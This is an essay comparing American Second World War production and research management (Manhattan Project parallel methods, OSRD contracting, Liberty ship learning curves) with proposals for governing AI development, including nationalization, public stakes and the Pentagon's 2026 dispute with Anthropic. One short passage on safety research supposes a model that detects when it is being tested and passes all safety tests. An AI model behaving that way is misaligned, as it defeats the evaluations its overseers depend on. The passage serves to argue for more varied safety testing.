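Historians disagree about who deserves credit for American war production. Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives most of it to business. Herman tells the story through two industrialists, William Knudsen of General Motors and the builder Henry Kaiser, according to Noahpinion's *Book Review*. In Herman's account, Roosevelt called on Knudsen in 1940 to oversee the contracts, and Knudsen avoided centralization, according to the Publishers Weekly review, also titled *Freedom's Forge*.

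Tank production supports Herman's side. The Army had built only 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, by hand and to different designs. It first turned to locomotive makers, who were used to building a few specialized machines at a time. Knudsen wanted mass production, so he went instead to K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler. Wanek also finds that engineers at the car companies solved production problems that the military's own designers could not, then passed the finished designs to smaller firms.

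Mark Wilson's *Destructive Creation* (2016) gives more credit to the state. The figures for public investment and the largest plants come from his research. Duncan's 2017 review, also titled *Destructive Creation*, quotes Wilson's description of business and government as "reluctant, contentious, and even bitter partners". Wilson also argues that companies shaped the popular memory of the war. *Historian’s Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II*, an account from his university, UNC Charlotte, describes an aggressive publicity campaign in which industry advertised its own contribution and dismissed the public sector's.

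Duncan admires Wilson's research but thinks Wilson sometimes claims more than it supports. For example, Wilson plays down the power of large corporations by pointing to the growing number of subcontractors, even though his own evidence shows that large firms dominated the main contracts.

Much of this disagreement is about whether paying for a factory or running it matters more. Herman is persuasive about management, since the government had nobody who could have replaced Chrysler's engineers. Wilson is more persuasive about investment, since it is hard to credit free enterprise alone with factories that private investors had declined to build. Some business leaders had openly fought public ownership. Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, worried that government enterprises would keep operating after the war, and asked whether it wasn't as essential to win the economic peace as to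 win the war.

### Contracts with private labs

Private investors already pay for most AI data centers, so they do not need a Defense Plant Corporation. Public ownership would make more sense for facilities that investors have no reason to build, such as a highly secure data center for military work or spare generating capacity for an emergency. The government could own these and lease them to a lab, as it leased the engine plant to Wright. Experience with machine tools suggests that a promise to buy unsold transformers or memory chips might cost the public little.

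The best contract would depend on the work. A fixed price suits a service that officials can specify and measure, such as running an existing model for a government agency. It is riskier for training a new model, because a lab could save money by doing less safety testing. Wartime inspectors could check an aircraft engine by running it for hours, but a dangerous tendency in a model may not appear in any test. Officials could remove the incentive to cut safety testing by paying for it at cost and fixing the price only of computing power.

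Licensed production would be technically easy, since a lab can copy its model weights to a rival in hours. Licensing might help if the leading lab lacked the chips to serve everyone who needed its model. But each copy would give foreign spies another target, and a lab that expected to hand its best work to competitors would have less reason to invest in it. American labs could also go to court to avoid cooperating, whereas the owners of Junkers's rivals had no real alternative.

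### Public stakes and nationalization

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in large AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump said their views on economics "aren't that far apart", as Deutscher (2026) reports in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. White House officials had been discussing a related plan with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for more than a year. Under that plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households.

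At the valuations the two companies were seeking in September 2026, half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth at least $1.7 trillion. That is much more than the government could easily pay, so it would have to get a stake of that size as a gift, through a tax, or as a condition of granting something the companies wanted.

Adam Thierer objects to all such plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both outright government ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalization. He argues that competition between companies reveals which ideas work, whereas a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

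An independent fund could hold shares without votes and leave decisions to the companies, which would answer much of Thierer's objection to official interference. The shares would also capture some of the gains from a company that grew enormously but reported little taxable profit. However, the stake would not give the public any control over how companies develop AI. It would also give the government a financial reason to regulate them leniently, because a safety rule that delayed a profitable model would reduce the dividend.

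Thierer's argument applies more to research than to buildings and equipment. The Defense Plant Corporation owned most of the new aircraft plants, but different companies still ran them and developed different aircraft.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to go much further than Sanders. He called for nationalizing the AI companies in a column for Zeteo in October 2026. After readers mistook his proposal for a bailout, he wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He thinks a few untrustworthy people control a weapon of mass destruction and that their control of it is a question of sovereignty, so he proposes using the Defense Production Act to take it from them.

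That Act is a poor tool for this because it no longer lets the government requisition property. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorized it. Ackerman's proposal would therefore need a new law, and the Constitution would require the government to pay for the property it took. The Second World War offers little precedent, because the government came to own plants mostly by paying for new ones to be built. Nationalization would put the weights and data centers under public control, but researchers could still leave, and whoever ran the government would hold concentrated power.

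### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would move in the opposite direction. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which one or more companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments all over the world can buy their shares. The government of the country where a company is based keeps the power to regulate it, including by blocking a dangerous product or stopping development until it meets safety standards. But it promises not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

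Bostrom wants these promises written into laws and treaties where possible. He also suggests placing some of the company's data centers abroad, so that other governments could seize them as a last resort if the host country broke the promises. He hopes that Chinese investors and officials with a share in the profits would feel less need to race, and that American elites with shares would resist expropriation.

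One objection to shareholder ownership is that rich people own most shares. Bostrom replies that nationalization by the United States would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

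This comparison is more informative about who would profit than about who would have control. In Bostrom's example, some founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each and ordinary shares carry one, so millions of investors might share the profits while a few people made the decisions. Governments might also restrict exports of the best models, so foreign shareholders would receive dividends but not the technology. Bostrom concedes that rivals would probably keep their own projects because of this, and argues only that they would have more reason to do so if the United States nationalized AI.

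A data center that a foreign government can seize protects investors from Washington but makes the weights easier to steal. The danger of such theft is why Aschenbrenner wants a government project. Bostrom also admits that ordinary regulation may be too slow if AI improves very quickly. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, or government representatives inside the company. The more closely the government was involved, the less investors would value the promise of independence.

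His best argument is that several AI companies or their parent companies already sell shares to the public, so governments could move toward his model without first creating a new institution. The wartime evidence for his model is less clear, because Roosevelt's government generally respected property and paid for what it used, but also took over companies that defied it.

### Plant seizures and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

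The government seized dozens of plants and businesses during the war. Ohly and Laurie's *Industrialists in Olive Drab* connects the War Department's seizures to labour disputes that threatened production. Duncan's review gives a wider range of reasons. Officials sometimes took over a plant to break a strike over wages, which helped the owners. They also seized companies that performed badly or refused to follow government rulings on union membership. In the best-known case, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office in April 1944.

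A seizure usually changed less than that scene suggests. An officer took formal charge, but most managers and workers stayed in their jobs. The machinery was fixed in place, and the government wanted more of a product that the plant was already able to make. Seizure was therefore an effective way to end a strike or enforce a ruling, but it could not supply expertise that the government lacked.

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to force Anthropic to change the terms of its contracts, which prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and two days later it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).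 On March 3 Hegseth designated the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how to fight within the law. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) supports the department's view that it need not rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. A federal appeals court ruled two to one on September 25 that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

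On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed similar pro-executive rulings three times since 2018.

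Unlike a wartime seizure, the designation pushed a supplier out instead of making it produce. Hegseth punished Anthropic and warned other contractors, but he did not get Claude on his terms. Taking the weights might have given him a working copy of the current model. He would still have needed people who could find its faults, adapt it to military systems and train its successor, and many of them worked for the company he was threatening.

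The Pentagon was able to exclude Claude partly because other American companies sold comparable models. If researchers in a single national project refused a particular kind of work, the government could replace the project's managers, but it would have no rival lab to turn to.

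## Running research when the right method is unknown

A single national AI project would also be in trouble if it chose the wrong research method. The Manhattan Project faced a similar danger, because in 1942 nobody knew the best way to make fissile material for an atomic bomb. It was the most centralized of the large American wartime programs, yet its leaders paid for several rival methods at once, which economists call parallel development.

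### Rival routes to bomb material

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it by its slightly lower weight. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor can make it from ordinary uranium.

By May 1942 American scientists were studying three ways to separate uranium and two kinds of reactor. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, quote an early history that called them "five horses running neck and neck". The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before any was proven to work, because even a short delay might let Germany get the bomb first.

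That November the project's leaders cancelled one method of separation, the centrifuge, and kept the heavy-water reactor only as a backup. They took the other three methods straight to full-size plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, thought that time mattered more than money and that even a wrong decision was better than none.

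The project added a fourth method, thermal diffusion, in 1944. The costs below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and cover construction and operation through 1945.

| Method and plant | How it worked | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12, Tennessee) | Magnets bent a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curved more sharply | $478 million | Constant breakdowns at first, but did the final enrichment |
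| Gaseous diffusion (K-25, Tennessee) | Pumps forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules crossed slightly faster | $512 million | Still had no usable barrier in mid-1944, but later did much of the early enrichment |
| Thermal diffusion (S-50, Tennessee) | Lighter molecules in a liquid uranium compound drifted toward a hot wall | $16 million | Enriched uranium very slightly |
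| Plutonium reactors (Hanford, Washington) | Neutrons turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which chemists then extracted | $390 million | Plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945 |

The three large plants took 73 percent of the Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion, while Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, took 4 percent. Trying several ideas in the laboratory was therefore fairly cheap, and most of the cost of parallel development came from building factories before anyone knew which would work.

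Experts repeatedly misjudged the methods. In late 1942 a review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT ranked gaseous diffusion first. It doubted that electromagnetic separation could make a useful amount of uranium-235, so it recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior advisers, disagreed because an electromagnetic plant could start in sections, whereas a gaseous diffusion plant would produce nothing useful until all of it was running. By the summer of 1944 gaseous diffusion was in such trouble that even the British, who had championed it, wanted to rely on the electromagnetic plant. If Groves had followed the experts' favorite each time, he would have given too few resources to one of the two methods he eventually needed.

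Skipping the pilot stage caused many of the problems. At Y-12, vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets. Groves had to shut down the first production unit in December 1943. At Hanford, the first large reactor lost power within hours of starting in September 1944, because the reaction produced xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. DuPont, the chemical company that built the reactor, had added many extra fuel tubes, which some of the scientists thought too cautious. Filling those tubes gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

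Thermal diffusion came from outside the project. The physicist Philip Abelson had moved to the Naval Research Laboratory in 1941 because it gave his work more support. Roosevelt wanted the Navy kept out of the bomb program, and the program's scientific leaders had twice judged Abelson's method too slow or too poorly understood to replace their own. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that the method could supply slightly enriched uranium to Y-12. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to build a plant with 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant. Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)* cites an estimate that the plant brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by only about a week.

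By 1945 the rival methods of enriching uranium had become stages of one process, described in the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*. The S-50 plant raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9 percent. K-25 raised it to 1.1 percent, then 7 and eventually 23 percent as more of the plant opened, and Y-12 raised it to as much as 90 percent. Probably none of the three plants alone could have supplied enough enriched uranium for a bomb that summer.

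One advantage of central control was that Groves could order one plant to feed another, while three companies competing for a contract would have had little reason to help each other. He had this option only because he had kept all of the methods going.

### How the plutonium gun failed

Scientists at Los Alamos had two ideas for setting off a bomb. In a gun design, an artillery barrel fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, and together they are large enough to explode. In an implosion design, explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. The gun was much closer to existing technology, so it received most of the people and equipment.

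*Technical Review to August 1944*, a chapter of the laboratory's history, describes implosion in 1943 as a standby. Seth Neddermeyer led the early tests in relative obscurity. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out that a faster, more even implosion would need less plutonium, which could also be less pure. On October 28 the laboratory's governing board decided to pursue implosion more intensively. According to the chapter, however, its actual priority rose slowly, because the engineers had organized their work around the gun method and could not change quickly.

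In the summer of 1944 the gun design for plutonium failed. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which gives off stray neutrons that would start the reaction too early and melt the two pieces before they met. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who discovered plutonium, had warned of this, and measurements confirmed it. The plutonium measured came from a small experimental reactor in Tennessee, one of the few trial plants the project built. Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun on July 17, according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*. Without implosion, the alternative design, the Hanford plutonium would have been useless for the war.

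Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month. Robert Bacher led a new division to design the implosion bomb, and George Kistiakowsky led another for its explosives. Conant sent every scientist Chicago and Tennessee could spare and hired all the civilian machinists he could find. In August, Groves told the Army's chief of staff that implosion bombs might be ready by the second quarter of 1945. The first test succeeded on July 16, 1945, about two weeks after that quarter ended, and an implosion bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki on August 9.

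Advocates of a central project can fairly count this reorganization as a success. A director with enough authority redirected a laboratory in weeks, when a group of independent contractors might have taken months. But Oppenheimer was expanding on existing work. A small team had been studying implosion for more than a year, and the laboratory had been enlarging that effort since the previous autumn. If he had ended it in 1943 to speed up the gun design, the reorganization would have had far less to build on.

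### The arithmetic of parallel development

Suppose there are n methods, each with probability p of success, and that they are independent, so one method's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Each method fails with probability 1 − p. They all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.4, a single method has a 40 percent chance of success. With four methods, the chance that all fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 percent. Each added method contributes less than the one before. The second adds 24 percentage points, the third 14 and the fourth 9.

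Methods are rarely independent, especially inside one organization. Suppose all four rely on the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being right. If it is right, each method works with probability 0.8, and if it is wrong, they all fail. Each method still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴), or just under 50 percent. The three extra methods add only about 10 points, and adding more that rely on the same assumption would never raise the chance above 50 percent.

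Now suppose two organizations run two methods each and rely on different assumptions, each with an even chance of being right. Each organization succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²), or 48 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.52², or 73 percent. The total number of methods is the same, but they no longer all depend on the same assumption.

The Manhattan Project had shared assumptions too. When Los Alamos opened in April 1943, nobody had measured how many neutrons uranium releases when fast neutrons split it, as they do in a bomb. Physicists thought it extremely unlikely that the number would be too low for a bomb to work. If they had been wrong, all the plants would have failed, however many ways of making bomb material Groves had paid for.

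The formula also leaves out cost, which the economist Richard Nelson addressed in an influential 1961 article that grew out of his work at the RAND Corporation. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that the Air Force should develop rival designs when it wanted a large technical advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system. Parallel work is particularly useful if early tests remove much of the uncertainty, because officials can then drop the weaker designs before the expensive stage.

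Suppose a trial of each of four methods costs $10 million and a full plant costs $400 million. Testing all four and building only the best costs $440 million, while building all four at once costs $1.6 billion. Groves chose something close to the expensive option because he could not wait for the trials. This may have been reasonable in a war, but it is much more extreme than what Nelson recommended.

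### How OSRD chose and dropped projects

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran most of its research differently. Its director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, persuaded Roosevelt to set up its predecessor, the National Defense Research Committee, in June 1940. The committee began with eight members and no laboratories. It contracted the research out, a radical step when the federal government funded almost no outside science except in agriculture. In total, OSRD spent $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts.

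Proposals for weapons research came from OSRD's own specialists, the armed services or allied governments. A section of experts turned each idea into a plan with a cost, a duration and a list of possible contractors. The committee voted at weekly meetings, and Bush made the final decision. He could approve urgent requests immediately. Medical research worked more like a modern grant system, with laboratories sending in proposals and panels of outside experts giving them letter grades.

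Contractors had a lot of freedom once they started. A typical contract named a problem in general terms and required a final report by a certain date, but did not say how to do the work. Many contracts ran for only about six months, on the understanding that OSRD would extend them if the research was going well. This made weak projects easier to end, since officials could let their contracts run out. Scientists often started work weeks or months before anyone signed the contract.

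Bush's first test for any project was whether it would help win this war. He favored the atomic bomb over advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. His committee was divided over whether to fund research on atomic fission at all, so it consulted physicists who were not deeply involved in the work. They recommended a much stronger effort but warned that useful results would probably take years.

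Gross and Sampat find that OSRD ran rival approaches side by side when a solution was uncertain and urgent, and worked in sequence when engineers could learn from each version how to improve the next. Its malaria program, the most extreme example of the parallel approach, tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. But soldiers used atabrine, which German chemists had developed before the war. Chloroquine, a much better drug, came too late to help.

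Radar work was more concentrated. British scientists had brought over the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of microwaves, so the main task was to improve a technology that already worked. OSRD put most of this work in one laboratory at MIT, which grew to almost 4,000 people. The committee rejected a proposal to divide the laboratory among several universities because it thought this would make the work less efficient.

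OSRD was less dispersed than its number of contracts suggests. MIT received 23 percent of the money, and ten universities together received more than 60 percent. Its divisions fought over projects, and security rules limited what they could tell each other. Gross and Sampat warn that much of the evidence for how well OSRD worked comes from the people who ran it. Still, it supported dozens of lines of research at once, and its leaders could concentrate or spread out the work to suit each problem.

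### Penicillin and synthetic rubber

In 1941 the Oxford scientist Howard Florey came to the United States for help in producing penicillin, which his laboratory could make only in tiny amounts. Companies could learn to grow far more of the mold that produces penicillin, or chemists could work out the molecule's structure and make it artificially. OSRD's medical committee backed both approaches.

The committee spread research on synthetic penicillin across nine companies, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Many of the companies were already working on it, so the committee gave them unfunded contracts, mainly to let them share results and patents. For natural penicillin, it persuaded reluctant drug companies to take part, arranged protection from antitrust law, and paid for clinical trials, while the companies paid for their own early production work. The War Production Board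 later recruited 20 firms to build large plants.

Some experts expected artificial penicillin within months, but the chemistry proved too hard. By June 1945, however, American companies were making nearly 650 billion units of natural penicillin a month, enough to treat about 650,000 patients, and the cost of 100,000 units had fallen from $20 to less than $1. OSRD then closed the artificial program, though chemists used what they had learned from it to make new penicillins in the 1950s.

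The penicillin program also showed a drawback of parallel development that the formula leaves out. Companies may have delayed building plants for natural penicillin because they feared that synthetic penicillin would soon make the plants worthless. A government can reduce this problem by promising to buy the product or by sharing the cost of the plants, as the Defense Plant Corporation did for penicillin.

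The government's promise to buy can matter more than its own research. War on the Rocks' *Ten Wartime Technologies at America's 250th* (2026) reports that the Army decided in 1936 to design all its aircraft engines for 100-octane fuel. Refiners could then build up capacity to make it before the war.

The government standardized synthetic rubber but kept two ways of making its main ingredient, butadiene. Officials chose one general-purpose rubber, which German chemists had developed from butadiene and styrene. The large tire and oil companies shared their patents and ran government plants to a common recipe. But oil companies wanted to make the butadiene from petroleum, while members of Congress from farm states wanted to make it from grain alcohol.

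In August 1942 Roosevelt asked the financier Bernard Baruch to settle the matter, together with Conant and the physicist Karl Compton. The government then built both kinds of plant, partly because of farm politics. Alcohol was more expensive, but the program turned out to need the alcohol plants, which started sooner and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943 and 1944. American production of synthetic rubber rose from roughly 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 800,000 in 1945.

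### When money alone would be enough

All of these programs began with a good deal of existing science. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how to tell when AI research has reached a similar stage. They call this stage the "runway", when researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a huge engineering effort could reach AGI within a few years.

Levin and Maas's argument depends on how easily researchers can divide up a problem. If the United States had spent 40 percent of its national income on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could list separate tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, and give each to a different team. Levin and Maas thought AI had most likely not reached that stage in 2020. As evidence, they noted that no AI lab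 had a budget of even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it.

They suggest six signs that AI is on the runway. The right-hand column compares them with the situation at the end of 2026.

| Sign | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A list of smaller problems that would add up to AGI | Partial. Labs agree on many weaknesses of their models, but not on a complete list |
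| A known relationship between resources and results | Partial. Developers can predict how more computing power reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but not every ability that follows |
| Progress depends more on equipment than on rare talent | Much stronger than in 2020, since AI systems now do some of the research themselves |
| Several approaches that teams can try at once | Yes. Developers can build larger models, train them by trial and error, or let them compute for longer before answering |
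| Quick feedback | Yes for mathematics and programming, but much slower for physical experiments or long-term safety |
| Labs and governments act as if the runway is near | Yes for companies, and increasingly for governments |

AI progress since 2020 has made the runway Levin and Maas describe look much closer. They mention GPT-3, a language model that cost an estimated $12 million to train, as perhaps the most startling recent advance. Developers have since built far larger models and added new training methods, and the best models can prove major open theorems and finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day. Levin and Maas thought it less likely that existing methods would be enough, but that possibility now looks much more plausible.

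Heavy spending is weaker evidence, because investors and governments can be wrong. The Defense Department spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993. Levin and Maas think the department badly misjudged how close it was to the kind of AI it wanted.

Growth in private spending has also undermined the paper's case for government money. Levin and Maas defined a runway project as one on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, about $80 billion a year, and thought this was effectively beyond private companies. Several companies now spend more than that each year, much of it on data centers. Additional public spending would compete with theirs for the same chips and electricity, so it would probably speed up AI development much less than it could have in 2020.

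An AI project would still need rival methods after reaching the runway, the point at which the path to the goal is clear. Levin and Maas place that point in 1942 for the atomic bomb, but two years later the plutonium gun design had failed and the K-25 uranium enrichment plant still had no usable barrier.

### Keeping several AI research programs alive

Competing labs keep pursuing different ideas partly because researchers can leave. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI committed early to making such models much larger. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic in 2021. Abelson did something similar when he took thermal diffusion to the Navy. In a single national project, a researcher who lost an argument with the director would have no other lab in the country to go to.

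However, rival labs are less independent than they look. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that the possible approaches to a scientific problem are often public knowledge, so separate teams may well choose the same one. The leading AI labs mostly train transformers on similar data, and they hire each other's staff. If a weakness in that approach kept it from reaching AGI, most of the labs would be affected. A central project could fund unfashionable alternatives that no company expects to be profitable.

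Whether its director would do so is less certain. Groves could fund rival methods because he had nearly unlimited money. An AI project would be short of chips, so every rival program would slow the main one. Suppose the main training run would take 80 days on all the project's chips. If four smaller research groups each used 5 percent of the chips, the run would take 100 days. A director who believed that China was a month behind might refuse to accept that 20-day delay.

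Small AI experiments are cheap compared with a full training run, so Nelson's conditions suggest a compromise in which a project tests many ideas on a small scale and puts most of its chips into the best one. But some methods work well in small models and badly in large ones, or the reverse, so the project would also need to try a few of the losing ideas at a larger scale.

OSRD's practices could help protect those ideas. Short, renewable contracts would make it easy to start new groups and let weak ones lapse. Reviewers with no stake in the main method could decide which contracts to renew, as the outside physicists did for fission. Congress could also reserve a fixed share of computing power that the director could not take back near a deadline, and give some of it to a lab outside the project.

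Variety matters even more in safety research. If a project uses four different tests for dangerous behavior, but all four work only when a model can't detect that it is being tested, a model that can detect testing could pass them all while the project's staff believe they are well protected.

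## Measuring how much speed was gained

People who want to run AI development like a war economy usually expect this to speed it up. American war production grew fast, but it is less clear how efficiently it grew or how much of the growth was due to central control.

### Aircraft and merchant ships

American factories built 5,865 aircraft in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944, according to Gropman. The table gives rounded totals for the main years of growth. The 1941 aircraft figure includes several thousand small civilian planes. Deadweight tons measure how much weight a ship can carry.

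| Year | Aircraft built | Roosevelt's aircraft target | Merchant ships built (million deadweight tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 26,000 | None for the year | 1 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 60,000 | 8 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 125,000 | 19 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | None for the year | 16 |

Shipyards met Roosevelt's 1942 target of 8 million tons, but aircraft makers reached only about 80 percent of theirs that year and 69 percent in 1943. Even so, the United States built about 304,000 aircraft between January 1940 and August 1945, compared with 158,000 in the Soviet Union, 132,000 in Britain, 120,000 in Germany and 76,000 in Japan. These counts understate the American lead, because American factories built large numbers of heavy bombers, while many German and Japanese aircraft were fighters.

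Gropman still rejects the idea of a production miracle. He points out that American industrial output rose 45 percent between 1941 and 1944, not much more than the 38 percent it rose between 1921 and 1924. The 1920s figure is somewhat inflated because it starts from a deep recession in 1921. But he is right that the country got its weapons largely by converting existing factories and building new ones with public money.

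### From first orders to full production

Mobilization took several years, not the 18 months that military planners and industrial leaders had expected (Hacker 2025, *Arsenal of Democracy*).

The first large orders came from abroad. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed for $25 million, several times the company's annual revenue. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 American aircraft and invested $72 million in the factories to build them. French money paid to double the floor space of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, which had been close to bankruptcy. This early investment may have brought American aircraft production forward by about a year.

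American mobilization started slowly. A hundred days after Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, the armed services had ordered 343. Spending on new war plants was about $2 billion in 1940, more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, manufacturers had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft they would build during the war, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). The paper dates the peak of economic mobilization to November 1943, three and a half years after Roosevelt's call.

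New designs took even longer. Engineers typically needed two or three years to get from the start of a design to the fifth aircraft, and factories needed at least another year to get from the fifth to the five-hundredth. Nearly every aircraft the United States built in large numbers was already in development by June 1940. The WPB therefore helped increase production of designs that predated it.

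Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, had a particularly slow start. Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, had visited the San Diego factory of Consolidated Aircraft, which designed the B-24 bomber. He thought its workers put aircraft together the way a tailor makes a suit. Ford planned to build one bomber an hour, but its engineers found that Consolidated had drawings for only about 80 percent of the B-24, and that many were inconsistent. Ford replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000.

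Construction of Ford's Willow Run bomber plant began in the spring of 1941, but the plant delivered only 56 bombers in 1942. It took longer to reach high output than many established aircraft factories, and at one point the government considered taking it over. By 1944 it was building bombers quickly and with remarkably little labour. Ford delivered about 6,800 complete B-24s, but by the time the plant was working well, the Army wanted the larger B-29. Ford knew more about mass production than almost any other company, but it couldn't quickly apply that knowledge to a product that had far more parts than a car and whose design kept changing.

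### The Liberty ship learning curve

The Liberty ship, a simple cargo ship based on a British design, provides the best-known evidence that wartime factories became more efficient. The first one, the *Patrick Henry*, took about eight months to build in 1941. By 1943 shipyards typically needed less than two months per ship, and they eventually built more than 2,700. Economists made the program a standard example of learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve with experience.

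They usually describe it with a learning curve:

H(n) = H(1) × n^(−b)

- H(n) is the number of hours of work that the nth ship takes.
- H(1) is the number of hours for the first ship.
- b measures how quickly the yard learns. Each doubling of total output multiplies the hours by 2^(−b).

Suppose the first ship takes 1 million hours and each doubling of the number of ships built cuts the hours per ship by 20 percent. The second ship takes 800,000 hours, the fourth 640,000, the eighth 512,000 and the sixteenth about 410,000.

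Shipyards were also adding cranes, welding equipment and space to assemble large sections, which complicates the measurement. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, measured this investment using National Archives records and found that including it changed the estimated rate of learning. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, attributes a large part of the rise in shipyard productivity to the extra capital.

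In the example above, suppose the new equipment alone would have cut the hours by 30 percent. Experience then accounts for a fall from 1 million hours to about 585,000, and the equipment for the rest. The yard's learning rate is therefore 12 to 13 percent per doubling, instead of 20. A planner who used the higher figure would expect too much from experience and order too few cranes.

Thompson also found that shipyards achieved part of the measured gain by letting quality fall. Some of the ships later cracked, so the hours saved in the yard overstate the overall saving.

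### Why busy aircraft plants improved

Aircraft plants reported similar gains. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. But the military tended to give orders to plants that it expected to perform well, so a plant might have built many aircraft because it was already efficient, rather than becoming efficient by building them. Ilzetzki found signs of this, in that plants with more accumulated output had already been more productive the year before.

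To separate cause from effect, he used monthly reports from 61 plants that built 83 aircraft models. The reports included the hours of work that went into the last aircraft each plant delivered that month, the floor space the plant used and the number of shifts it ran. He calculated total factor productivity, the output from a combined unit of labour and capital, using floor space as his main measure of capital.

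Ilzetzki then looked for changes in demand that were unrelated to a particular plant's efficiency. If the military decides it needs more bombers and fewer training aircraft, for example, every bomber plant is likely to get more orders, whether or not it is well run. He therefore predicted demand for each plant and model from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at all the other plants. He also compared each production line with its own earlier performance and removed changes that affected the whole industry in a given month.

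Ethan Ilzetzki estimates that a 1 percent increase in demand for American military aircraft raised total factor productivity in the plants that built them by about a third of a percent within a year. The gain was about twice as large in plants that were already using their buildings and equipment heavily at the start of the war. He calls this "learning by necessity", because plants without the spare capacity to fill a new order by adding a shift had to find a better method. These plants moved from building each aircraft largely by hand to assembly lines, sent more work to outside suppliers, and did more to reduce absenteeism.

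Longer working hours do not explain the gains. The median plant ran at 52 percent of its round-the-clock capacity at the end of 1942, and that share then fell while productivity rose sharply.

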